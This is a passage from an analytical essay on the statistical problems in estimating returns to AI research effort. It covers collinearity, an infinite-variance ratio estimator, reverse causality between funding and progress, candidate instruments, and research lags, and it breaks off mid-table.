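A short record may also depend on a single discovery, such as Stockfish's neural network. For language models, the obvious candidate is the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all leading language models now use. Ho and colleagues estimate that it had the same effect as a 7.2-fold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress.

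*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which draws on experiments as well as theory, gives the transformer a much larger role. At 2023 levels of compute, it attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, and most of the rest to correcting the balance between model size and training data.

If 72% is right, an estimate based on one decade depends partly on luck. Suppose discoveries of this size arrive at random, once a decade on average. A decade would then have a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. Applying the 72% share to the r of 1.22 above gives an estimate of 0.34 for a decade with no such discovery and 2.1 for a decade with two, even though the true returns are the same.

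Even with a model that allows for jumps, like the one for Stockfish, the analyst must estimate how often jumps occur, and one or two examples provide little evidence of that.

### Why the ratio can have no finite standard error

Even if the estimates of λ and β are each fairly well behaved, their ratio r = λ/β can take extreme values, because the estimate of β may be close to zero. Suppose the estimate of β has a 2% chance of lying within 0.1 of zero. It then has about a 1% chance of lying within 0.05 of zero, and r is twice as large at 0.05 as at 0.1. Doubling the size of an extreme value therefore only halves its probability.

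A standard error is the square root of an average squared deviation. Doubling an extreme value quadruples its square but only halves the probability of a value at least that large, so the average is infinite. This happens whenever the estimate of β has some probability density at zero, unless the estimate of λ always approaches zero along with it.

Using US productivity data, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They estimated r at 0.245, but its standard error over 100 bootstrap runs was 17.4. They note that the true standard error should be infinite, so another 100 runs could give a very different figure. In six of the runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding those six runs reduced the standard error of r to 0.056.

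The Stockfish estimate of β is about seven standard errors above zero. Values near zero are so unlikely that the reported standard error of 0.15 is still a useful guide.

Percentiles do not have this problem, since they exist however extreme the largest values are, but they can be hard to interpret when the denominator might be zero. When Ho and colleagues left the transformers out of their data, the central halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means efficiency is falling, and one near zero means progress is almost infinitely fast. Read literally, the interval allows for extremely rapid progress or decline and rules out only slow change.

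### What the remedies cost

More frequent readings help average out short-term luck in research, but they don't lengthen the history. A monthly series for the past decade would still include the invention of the transformer only once. Reading errors also stay the same size while the growth between readings shrinks. In the example of steady growth above, moving from yearly to half-yearly readings would double the false β, from 1.4 to 2.9. More accurate readings would be more useful, but they depend largely on AI companies disclosing training compute and staff numbers, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

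**Errors-in-variables models** include measurement error explicitly and correct for it, but the analyst has to know how large the error is. If the estimate of λ is 0.2 and error accounts for half of the relevant variation in measured effort, the corrected value is 0.4. If error could account for between 30% and 70% of that variation, the corrected value could be between 0.29 and 0.67.

If the size of the measurement error in research effort is unknown, an analyst can correct for it with a second measure of effort whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. That condition is doubtful for paper counts and headcounts, which may both miss work that companies keep secret. For efficiency, an analyst could take the starting level from one benchmark and the growth from another, so that the same error does not enter both. This requires good series from two benchmarks, and many models have results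 on only one.

Ho and colleagues ran a hold-out test on about 90 versions of their equation, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the models left out. Several others did about as well, and the best had an average squared error of 0.0485, compared with 0.0486 for the preferred version. Together, the ten best versions are consistent with halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions with very different rates of progress can predict a model's error about equally well, so this test cannot show which rate is right.

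Leaving out one model at a time is also an easy test to pass, because models from the same period remain in the data. Leaving out the last few years would test a forecast better, but it would remove much of the data in a series this short.

An informative prior that makes values of β near zero very unlikely prevents extreme estimates of r. Erdil and colleagues generally recommend fairly uninformative priors, because researchers who already know the data may build it into the prior and so count it twice. They would allow a narrower prior only where there are good independent reasons for it.

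The choice of prior matters a great deal when the data are this weak. Combining the NeurIPS interval for r of 0.44 to 4.9 with a prior centred on 0.5 that has 90% of its probability between about 0.2 and 1.1 gives an estimate of about 0.7. An equally narrow prior centred on 2 gives about 1.7. Both priors are defensible given the range of values from older fields, yet the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

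## Separating duplicated effort from ideas getting harder to find

Extra research effort can bring disappointing results for two reasons. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, which means a low λ, or the easier ideas may have run out, which means a high β. Data from steady growth can identify the ratio of the two exponents but not their separate values.

### Why steady growth hides the exponents

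Suppose efficiency and effort both double every year. If λ and β are both 1, each year's growth in effort doubles the pace of progress, and the loss of easy ideas halves it. If both are 0.4, duplication limits the gain from doubled effort to 32%, but doubled efficiency lowers the pace by only 24%. These effects also cancel, since 1.32 × 0.76 ≈ 1. Both pairs of values therefore produce the same history and an r of 1.

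The same thing happens at any steady rates of growth. The balanced-growth condition, λ g_I = β g_A, is one equation in two unknowns, λ and β, so every pair of exponents with the ratio λ/β = g_A/g_I fits equally well.

### What a sudden rise in effort would reveal

Now suppose effort jumps tenfold and then goes back to doubling every year. The pace of progress rises at once by a factor of 10^λ, which is 2.5 if λ is 0.4 and 10 if λ is 1. The table follows both cases, with the pace as a multiple of its old value and efficiency as a multiple of what it would have been without the jump:

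| Years after the jump | Pace if λ = β = 0.4 | Pace if λ = β = 1 | Efficiency if λ = β = 0.4 | Efficiency if λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Efficiency ends up ten times as high in both cases because r is 1 in both. With the higher exponents, most of the gain comes in the first year, while growth with the lower ones is slower at first but lasts much longer.

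An analyst would need frequent measurements to see the difference clearly, because the two rates of progress are almost identical one year after the jump. Averaged over that first year, progress is 3.5 times as fast as before with the higher exponents and 2.1 times as fast with the lower ones, a much smaller contrast than 10 against 2.5.

### How correlation shrinks the sample

Real series never grow at perfectly constant rates, so it is usually possible to separate the exponents. It can still be very hard if efficiency and effort rise closely together, a problem called collinearity.

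Let ρ be the correlation between log A and log I. A straight-line prediction of log I from log A then accounts for a share ρ² of its variance. Only the remaining share, 1 − ρ², can show what effort does when efficiency is held fixed. In a linear regression with n observations, the variance of the estimated λ is

σ² / (n V (1 − ρ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of log I. The correlation has the same effect on precision as cutting the sample from n to n(1 − ρ²). The same factor applies to β.

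The loss is modest until the correlation is very high. For a series of 67 observations:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | Standard errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 0.974 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 7.1 |

The estimate of r avoids most of this loss. The errors in the exponents λ and β tend to be in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in their ratio.

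For AI, the formula suggests that research effort would have to depart widely from its usual relationship with efficiency before an analyst could estimate λ precisely. Suppose the analyst has fourteen yearly growth rates, each with random variation of about 30%. If effort typically departs from that relationship by 10%, the standard error of λ is 0.3/(0.1 × √14), or about 0.8, which is too large to distinguish 0.4 from 1. If the typical departure is 50%, the standard error falls to 0.16.

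### Epoch AI's refit of the US data

Erdil and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.974 in the table from Bloom and colleagues' US productivity data for 1948 to 2014. They concluded that these 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

They nevertheless fitted the law to the data by maximum likelihood. Productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which ruled out a regression on the logarithm of its growth rate. The fit gave a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51), a λ of 1.33 (0.82) and an r of about 0.25. The standard error of r was 0.056, assuming λ is positive.

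A separate calculation, based on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, gave similar standard errors of 2.55 for β and 0.87 for λ. By the rule above, the standard error of λ would have been about 0.19 if the two series had varied as much but independently.

The estimate of r looks far more reliable. Dividing productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research effort growth of 5.15% a year gives 0.27, close to the fitted value. Lowering both exponents by one standard error gives an r of 0.18, and raising both by one standard error gives 0.27, although λ is four times as high in the second case.

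The data provide little support for the assumption that λ is positive, meaning that more research speeds up progress. The test against λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, and λ was negative in 6 of 100 bootstrap runs, which suggests a p-value of about 0.06. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

If λ were zero, productivity growth would not depend on the number of researchers. Growth per researcher would still have fallen steeply, because the number of researchers rose. Of the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report, a factor of 23 comes from the increase in research effort and less than a factor of two from slower productivity growth. The fall is evidence that ideas became harder to find only if the extra researchers contributed to growth.

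However, a p-value of 0.13 is only weak evidence that they contributed nothing. The estimate of λ plus or minus two standard errors runs from about −0.3 to 3, a range that includes no effect, strong duplication and no duplication. If the true λ were 1 and the standard error 0.82, a test at the 5% level would detect the effect only about 23% of the time.

The measure of effort may also be flawed. It is based on US investment in intellectual property, which includes spending on music, books and films as well as research. A poor measure could be only weakly related to productivity even if research itself mattered a great deal.

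Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes researchers drove US productivity must do so for independent reasons. Such reasons are easy to find, since people have to invent new technologies, but these reasons don't give a value for λ. Erdil and colleagues also think their result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism of how Bloom and colleagues chose their input measures.

### Ways to separate the exponents

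**Sharp changes in input growth** offer the most direct way to separate the two effects. The number of tests run on Stockfish varied enough to give usable estimates of both exponents, and AI companies may now be producing a similarly sharp change. If the inference compute behind OpenAI's 100-fold surge in internal coding had a 5% weight in research effort, the surge would have raised total effort by about 26% in six months, on top of its normal growth. The pace of progress would then have risen by about 10% if λ is 0.4 and 26% if λ is 1. Published estimates of efficiency growth are much too rough to distinguish a 10% rise from a 26% rise, but a company's own records might be precise enough.

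A λ estimated from a sudden change in research effort might not apply to gradual growth. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and shortages of talent to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it expands slowly. An estimate from a hiring surge could therefore be too low to explain decades of steady expansion. It might be better suited to forecasting sudden automation, although adding copies of an AI system would not cause a shortage of talent.

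**Comparisons across laboratories** use differences between companies instead of changes over time. If two companies have equally efficient software, the one with four times the research effort should progress 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and four times as fast if λ is 1. Whitfill and Wu write the law of motion in a form that allows this comparison, since every company has the same exponents and scale constant but its own series for efficiency and effort. They use it to study how well compute can replace researchers, not to estimate λ.

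The weakness of this approach is that companies learn from each other. A company that is behind can improve quickly by copying the leader, with little research of its own. Effort then appears to matter less than it does, which lowers the estimate of λ. The leader's slower growth also looks like ideas getting harder to find, which raises the estimate of β. Both errors make the estimate of r too low.

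**Comparisons across subfields** avoid some of this copying but have a more basic problem. Efficiency in computer vision and efficiency in linear programming are measured in different units, so each field needs its own θ. If both fields are in balanced growth, the data from each can then identify only that field's r. Adding more such fields does not help, however different their growth rates are.

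Pooling fields also assumes that they share the same exponents, which they probably don't. Assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for computer chips and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, depending on the calculation. Firms also differ widely. Bloom and colleagues followed 1,712 US companies over two decades, and growth in sales per unit of research effort rose at 22% of them, although it fell steeply on average.

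**Fixing λ from outside evidence** leaves only β and θ to estimate. With readings of efficiency A₀, A₁ and A₂ on three dates, Erdil and colleagues show that β must satisfy

(A₂^β − A₀^β) / (A₁^β − A₀^β) = R₂/R₁

where R₁ and R₂ are the running totals of I^λ from the first date to the second and third dates. If efficiency and effort both double every year and the readings are a year apart, the left side equals 2^β + 1 and the right side equals 2^λ + 1. The estimate of β is then whatever value the analyst assumed for λ. The calculation gives a definite answer, but all the information about the separate exponents came from the assumption.

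Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because they found no consensus on its value. They also measure research effort as spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented researchers because they earn less. λ should therefore be higher for their measure than for a headcount, so an analyst who borrows λ from another study should check how that study measured effort.

As a check, they repeated their calculations with λ at 0.75. For chips, research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. The implied β drops from 0.19 to 0.15, but r stays at 5.1 because λ and β fall in the same proportion. The choice of λ matters more where the trend is weak. By one of their measures of progress against cancer, research productivity falls by 0.6% a year with λ at 1 but rises by 0.4% with λ at 0.75.

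### When the ratio is enough

The ratio r is enough to forecast long-run growth and whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in which the exponents again appear only as a ratio, multiplied by the effect of efficiency on capability and the effect of capability on research effort.

The same is true in Erdil and colleagues' simple model of a whole economy, where research effort depends on the stock of capital and economic output pays for new capital. If a 1% rise in capital raises output by α%, growth accelerates without limit when r + α is greater than 1. If α is 0.3, the threshold for r is 0.7 instead of 1.

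Forecasting timing requires estimates of both λ and β. Suppose efficiency is doubling every year when AI takes over all the research, and r is 1.5. The law of motion, taken literally, then implies that efficiency becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) × 0.69) years. That is about 7 years if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but about 3 years if λ is 1.5 and β is 1. Other bottlenecks would slow progress before then, but the difference in speed would matter to anyone preparing.

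The exponents also affect how quickly progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. If efficiency had been doubling every year until then, its growth rate five years after effort levelled off would be 42% of the old rate with β at 0.4, but only 22% with β at 1.

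## Reverse causality between progress and investment

The methods described so far treat research effort as the cause and progress as the effect. In AI, progress probably also increases effort, because a developer whose models improve can raise more money, hire more people and buy more chips. Effort and efficiency would then rise together even if the extra effort achieved little. This reverse causality can bias an estimate of r upward or downward.

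### When funding only follows progress

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate for reasons that have nothing to do with research effort, so λ and β are both zero. Funders watch this progress and set effort by the rule

I = c A^κ

Here c is a constant, and κ is the percentage by which funders raise effort when efficiency rises by 1%. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives g_I = κ g_A, so the ratio estimate is

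g_A/g_I = 1/κ

The ratio measures only how strongly funders react to progress. Extra effort would change nothing, so efficiency would keep growing at its old rate even if research were fully automated. But if κ is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that fully automated research would accelerate. If κ is 1.25, the ratio is 0.8, and the analyst would wrongly forecast a slowdown.

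The data on AI are consistent with this explanation. If efficiency triples every year and κ is 0.8, effort grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, which is within the two- to threefold range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for annual staff growth.

Fitting the law of motion to the whole series does not help if funding follows the rule closely. Substituting c A^κ for I makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λκ − β), which is constant whenever β = λκ. This condition holds if λ and β are both zero, and also if effort matters and r really is 1/κ, so the two cases produce identical histories.

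However, reverse causality does not always distort the ratio. If research effort is the only source of progress and growth is balanced, g_A/g_I equals r regardless of why funders invested. The ratio gives a wrong estimate of r when something other than research effort drives progress and that progress then attracts investment.

### When effort responds to prospects

A more realistic case is that effort has some effect and laboratories also react to how promising the research looks. The logarithmic form of the law of motion then needs an extra term, u:

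log g_A = log θ + λ log I − β log A + u

The term u is positive when a given amount of research yields more than usual, for example just after someone discovers a new kind of training method. Suppose laboratories raise effort by γ% when u improves the pace of progress by 1%. The analyst cannot observe u, so a regression credits part of its effect to effort. In a large sample,

estimated λ = λ + γU/(γ²U + Q)

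where U is the variance of u, and Q is the variance of changes in effort that have nothing to do with prospects or with the level of efficiency.

The estimate of λ is too high if γ is positive and too low if γ is negative. A negative γ means that laboratories add staff when progress stalls. For example, if a manager doubles a team after a failed training run, high effort coincides with slow progress, which makes effort appear less productive than it is.

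The bias can be large. Suppose prospects and unrelated changes in effort both typically vary by 20%, and γ is 0.5 or −0.5. Let the true exponents be close to those fitted for the chess program Stockfish, with efficiency growing 2.4 times as fast as effort:

| How laboratories react | Estimated λ | Estimated β | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore prospects | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| They add effort when prospects improve | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
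| They add effort when progress stalls | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The estimate of β changes because the regression still has to fit the long-run trend. With a higher λ, growing effort should have sped up progress more than it did, and a higher β offsets this.

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues say that the bias could go either way, depending on people's preferences. Volunteers may enjoy testing a program that is improving quickly, or they may run more tests when improvements are hard to find.

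### Evidence that AI investment follows results

Success in AI probably attracts investment more often than it drives it away. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors fund most of their spending. Research budgets therefore depend largely on what investors expect future models to do, and a model release that raises those expectations could increase research effort before the model earns much.

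Companies can also redirect resources they already have. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. On that reading, the models improved first and the company then gave them more compute.

The longer record is harder to interpret. The rise in Nvidia's revenue that Douglas and Verstyuk report coincided with the success of deep learning, but Nvidia's chips also made much of that success possible.

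Douglas and Verstyuk mention that funding also fell during the "AI winters" of 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when researchers ran into intellectual obstacles, as one would expect if money follows prospects. These periods do not stand out as exceptions in their model, but this is weak evidence that the lost funding did little harm. Their data before 2000 have only one reading per decade, so a six-year slump could easily fall between two readings.

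None of this gives a value for κ. The closest quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is the extra budget that a given improvement in capability brings in, through revenue or fundraising. Their only evidence is revenue growth rates, and companies disclose revenue too rarely for anyone to isolate the effect of one release. They call for credible estimates of how the cost of raising money changes when a company's models improve.

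Growth rates can give a range for κ only in the limiting case where progress caused all the growth in staff. In that case, if efficiency tripled every year, κ would be between 0.63 and 1, and the ratio estimate would be between 1 and 1.6. An analyst who assumed instead that staff caused all the progress would calculate the same range for the ratio from the same figures and interpret it as r.

### AI tools as a source of research effort

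Progress no longer raises effort only through investors. Better AI tools also let each researcher do more, so progress raises effective effort even if the company hires nobody. A constant undercount of effort would not affect the ratio, but leaving out this gain produces an undercount that grows with A.

Suppose effective effort is L × A^s, where L is the number of researchers and s is the percentage by which each researcher's output rises when efficiency rises by 1%. An analyst who counts only people measures effort growth as g_L, although the true figure is g_L + s g_A. If r_L is the ratio based on headcount, the true returns are given by

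1/r = 1/r_L + s

If r_L is 1 and s is 0.3, r is 0.77. Fitting the law of motion to headcount produces the same error, because the help from AI tools hides part of the slowdown, and the analyst would estimate the fishing-out exponent as β − sλ instead of β.

Researchers know s only from rough measures of productivity. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI tools helped programmers at all, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential trial in which the tools lowered productivity (Becker et al., 2025). Since then, technical workers in a METR survey have reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times in April 2026. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more research.

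These figures would lower the ratio noticeably. Suppose staff, compute and efficiency all triple every year, so that r is 1 before allowing for AI tools. Suppose also that staff have a weight of one third, roughly their share of the cost of training leading models in a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the reported gains built up over fourteen months, r falls to between 0.85 and 0.92 using the METR survey's figures and to 0.73 using Anthropic's.

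Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make 0.73 too low. The assumed growth in efficiency also predates these tools. If they have since sped up progress, the true r would be higher than calculated here.

An analyst who makes this correction should not also count the compute that runs the AI tools as a separate input, because that would count the tools' help twice. A forecaster who estimates r from headcount and then adds a feedback loop from AI tools also double-counts, since the estimate of r already includes the tools' past contribution.

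### What economists have used as instruments

An analyst who adds a second equation for funding still needs an instrument, a variable that changes funding without directly changing progress, to estimate both equations from the same two series. Cunningham and colleagues include a funding loop in one version of their model, where better AI produces more income and the income pays for more chips.

Suppose a change in the tax rules is a valid instrument for research effort. If it raises effort by 10% and the pace of progress by 4%, and affects progress only through effort, λ is about 0.4. This estimate uses only the change in effort caused by the tax rules, so it isn't biased by other changes in effort that responded to the prospects for progress.

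Economists have used taxes as an instrument. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, used changes in US federal and state tax incentives for research to estimate how much one firm's research benefits others. They found that the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid. Myers and Lanahan (2022) also found large benefits to other firms from a US Department of Energy programme for small businesses, using the extra grants that some states give to match federal awards.

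A promising area of medical research would normally attract both more grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and more private patents. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used only the funding differences created by rigid rules in NIH peer review, which sometimes give one area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. It found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net 2.3 additional patents by private companies.

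In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every major change since the Second World War in US congressional appropriations for research at five federal agencies. They classified the changes by motive and used control variables to isolate those that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to other causes of productivity growth. They tracked the economy for up to 15 years after each change, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021.

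For nondefence research, a change that increased the stock of government research capital by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. For defence research, there was little evidence of a lasting gain.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's study also shows how hard it is to find an instrument that affects progress only through research effort. After an increase in nondefence research funding, state and local governments gradually built more schools, roads and power systems, which also raise productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore subtracted an estimate of infrastructure's contribution. After this adjustment, they estimated that a 1% rise in government research capital directly raised productivity by about 0.11%.

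That figure offers a rough check on estimates of r for the US economy. Government research capital averaged 6.6% of GDP over the period and business research capital 6.3%. If business research were equally productive for its size, a 1% rise in all research capital would raise productivity by about 0.2%. This is close to the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues fitted without an instrument, but it depends heavily on the assumption about business research.

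### Possible instruments for AI

Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish that had plenty of data and plausibly affected progress only through the number of tests. They found none for which this was much more plausible than assuming that testing did not respond to progress. Several events in AI look more promising at first, but each has the same weakness to some degree.

Chip export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. This reduces their compute for experiments, but also for final training runs. If a developer secretly rents chips abroad, analysts will underestimate its training compute and so overestimate its efficiency.

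Export controls can also redirect research, because a company short of chips has more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them. Suppose the controls cut research effort by 20% and λ is 0.4. The pace of progress should then fall by about 9%. If the search for cheaper algorithms also raised the pace by 10%, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the analyst would conclude that λ is about zero. The US government also has more reason to tighten controls when Chinese AI is advancing quickly, so reverse causality remains a problem.

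Supply shortages are not a valid instrument for research investment if AI progress causes them. When a successful model leads companies to order more chips, chips become scarce because AI's prospects are good. A shortage caused by a factory fire or an earthquake would be better, since neither depends on the state of AI research, but it would still affect training runs as well as experiments.

Data centre cancellations caused by local opposition come closer to a usable instrument, because residents who object are probably not reacting to the prospects of a particular company's research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had abandoned $85 billion of projects in three years.

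To use the cancellations, researchers would need to know which companies had planned to use the sites, how much of the capacity was for research, and whether the companies found replacements. Opposition may also have grown as AI became more prominent. Comparing companies within the same months would remove that shared trend but leave few cases.

**Visa changes** affect the supply of researchers, and a visa lottery would make some of that variation random. The simplest comparison is between companies that applied for similar numbers of visas and won different shares of them. But a company can employ a rejected applicant in another country, in which case its research effort hardly changes. If the applicant joins a rival instead, the rival's published results may help the original company. A general tightening of visa rules is a worse instrument than a lottery because it also affects universities,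 chip designers and other sources of progress.

A valid instrument might still be too weak to be useful. In a simple linear regression, using an instrument divides the standard error by roughly the instrument's correlation with effort. If chip supply explained 10% of the variation in effort, the correlation would be 0.32 and the standard error would be about three times as large. For Stockfish, the standard error of λ would rise from 0.079 to about 0.25, and the estimate of 0.39 would no longer differ significantly from zero.

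This extra noise is a reason Erdil and colleagues do not expect an instrument to help much with US productivity, where the effect of research effort was already too uncertain to detect. They think reverse causality is a serious problem only for their Stockfish result.

Estimating the returns to both compute and staff requires two instruments, such as a shock to chip supply for compute and a shock to visas for staff. Calculating r also requires β. To estimate β, an analyst would need to see whether a laboratory that is less efficient because it lost resources in the past now improves faster at the same level of effort.

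The weights on staff and compute are easier to protect from reverse causality than r is. Douglas and Verstyuk took their weights from payroll shares, so investment that responds to progress could not bias them. But such weights give only the relative importance of each input, not how much research effort as a whole contributes.

### Why using earlier effort is not enough

Reverse causality can remain a problem even when a study compares this year's progress with last year's effort, as is common. Progress in 2026 can't have caused hiring in 2025, but labs may have hired then because they expected that progress.

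AI is particularly prone to this problem because investors fund companies based on expectations. Suppose that early tests of a new method go well in 2025. The company shows the results to investors, raises money and doubles its staff, and efficiency jumps in 2026. The new staff may have caused some of the jump, but the method would have produced much of it without them. A regression on the previous year's effort attributes the whole jump to the new staff.

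The shortcut of using earlier effort helps less when funders can better foresee research prospects. In the table's example, the true λ was 0.4, but the estimate was 0.8 because laboratories reacted to good prospects. Suppose instead that last year's effort drives this year's progress, and that funders can foresee half of the variance in this year's prospects. The estimate is then 0.62, so using earlier effort removes a little less than half of the bias. If funders could foresee all of the variance, it would remove none.

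Using effort from several years earlier would reduce the influence of foresight, since investors know less about the distant future. But a field that looked promising three years ago may still be promising today. Effort from that long ago may also have little effect on current progress, depending on how long research takes to produce results.

Fieldhouse and Mertens dealt with anticipation more directly. They dated each funding change by when Congress approved it rather than when agencies spent the money, which was often much later, and looked for decisions that people had largely not expected. AI companies publish no comparable record of their research budgets, so outsiders cannot tell which increases were unexpected. The companies could tell from their own plans, or they could avoid the problem by assigning extra staff and compute to teams at random.

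## Time lags between research and measured gains

The law of motion contains no delay, so research effort today raises efficiency today. In practice, a team may work on an idea for months, and outsiders see the benefit only when a company releases a model that uses it. An analyst who divides this year's progress by this year's effort compares gains with the wrong research. How much this matters for r depends on how steadily effort has grown.

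### From project to benchmark score

Measured progress in AI comes after four delays:

1. A team starts a project and works until it has an idea that succeeds in small experiments.
2. A developer adopts the idea in a large training run.
3. The developer trains the model, tests it and releases it to the public.
4. Someone runs the model on a benchmark and publishes the score.

Companies rarely disclose when a project began, so outsiders know little about how long it takes to find an idea. The delay between training and release is sometimes public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then released it and published its benchmark scores on the same day in March 2023.

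Public dates also give a rough idea of how long adoption takes. The table includes the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its network for each piece of text:

| Idea | First publication | Earlier milestone | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-1, June 2018 (1 year) | GPT-3, May 2020 (3 years) |
| Mixture of experts in large language models | January 2017 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 (4 years) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (8 years) |
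| Writing out reasoning step by step | January 2022 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 (2.7 years) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (3 years) |

The choice of milestone can change the measured lag by years. Part of the lag may also have come from waiting for larger models, since Ho's overview for Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

These intervals are probably longer than the lag that belongs in the law of motion, which should be the average delay per unit of effort. Suppose one researcher proposes a method in 2017, and a hundred researchers spend 2020 making it work in a model released in 2021. The average delay per researcher-year is only about one year, even though the idea took four years to reach the public.

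### When a lag changes the estimate

If gains appear L years after the research behind them, the law of motion becomes

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I(t − L)^λ

Here I(t − L) is research effort L years ago. When effort grows at a constant rate g_I, past effort is a fixed fraction of current effort, I(t) e^(−g_I L). Substituting this gives

(dA/dt)/A = [θ e^(−λ g_I L)] A^(−β) I(t)^λ

The lag changes only the scale constant (in square brackets). For example, if effort triples every year and the lag is two years, the effort behind today's gains was a ninth of today's effort. If λ is 0.4, an analyst who ignored the lag would estimate θ at about 0.4 times its true value but would still estimate r correctly. The same is true if the gains from each year's research arrive over several years, as long as the pattern of delays stays the same.

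The ratio estimate is wrong when effort's growth rate changes. Suppose effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year before 2020 and 1.0 a year afterwards, and the lag is two years. Between 2020 and 2024, measured effort rises by 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 log units. But the gains in those years came from research done between 2018 and 2022, when effort rose by 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.4 log units. Dividing by 4.0 instead of 2.4 understates r by 40%.

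In this example, each extra year of lag adds 20 percentage points to the error:

| Lag | Rise in the effort behind the gains of 2020–2024 | Error in r from ignoring the lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 3.2 | −20% |
| 2 years | 2.4 | −40% |
| 3 years | 1.6 | −60% |

A longer period reduces the error. Over the decade from 2020 to 2030, a two-year lag would understate r by only 16%.

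Correcting the dates removes only part of the error in the ratio, because efficiency growth also takes time to adjust to faster growth in effort. Suppose λ and β are both 0.4, so r is 1, and growth was balanced before the surge. Efficiency then rises by only about 0.95 log units between 2020 and 2024. The ratio is 0.24 with the wrong dates and 0.40 with the right ones.

The error goes the other way when effort growth slows. If effort grew by 1.0 log units a year before 2020 and 0.2 a year afterwards, measured effort would rise by 0.8 in the four years after 2020, while the effort behind the gains would rise by 2.4. The ratio would be three times too high. This mistake would be easy to make if a company stopped hiring because AI systems had taken over some of the work. Gains from earlier hiring would keep arriving, so the returns to research would appear to have jumped.

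Existing estimates for AI do not account for these lags. Cunningham and colleagues' ratio of 1 compares hiring and gains from mismatched years. A lag makes this mismatch more serious, because hardly any of the hiring they count could have contributed to gains that end in 2023.

An unrecognised lag can also distort a fit to the whole series. If effort jumps tenfold and the gains start a year later, progress in the first year looks the same as before. In a model without a lag, that year's data would pull the estimate of λ towards zero.

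### How economists estimate lags

Economists have studied these delays since at least the 1960s. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, described the standard approach, called a distributed lag. It replaces current research spending R with a weighted sum of present and past spending:

w₀R(t) + w₁R(t − 1) + w₂R(t − 2) + …

Each weight measures how much research of a given age contributes today. A company runs many projects at different stages, so Griliches expected the weights to form a rough bell shape. For a company's own research, he expected the peak at three to five years and little of the private benefit to remain after ten.

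Another approach is to examine individual projects. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used two earlier studies of industrial projects to estimate the average lag from spending to project completion, and from completion to commercial use. The two lags totaled about 1.2 to 2.5 years. This is well below the usual time from the start of a project to marketing, because companies spend most of the money late in a project.

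Statistical studies of productivity usually find longer lags, especially for basic and public research. The table combines Pakes and Schankerman's figures with results from Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, a survey of the field, and from Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*:

| Research | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics projects | Project records | 1.2 years on average |
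| Machinery projects | Project records | 2.4 years on average |
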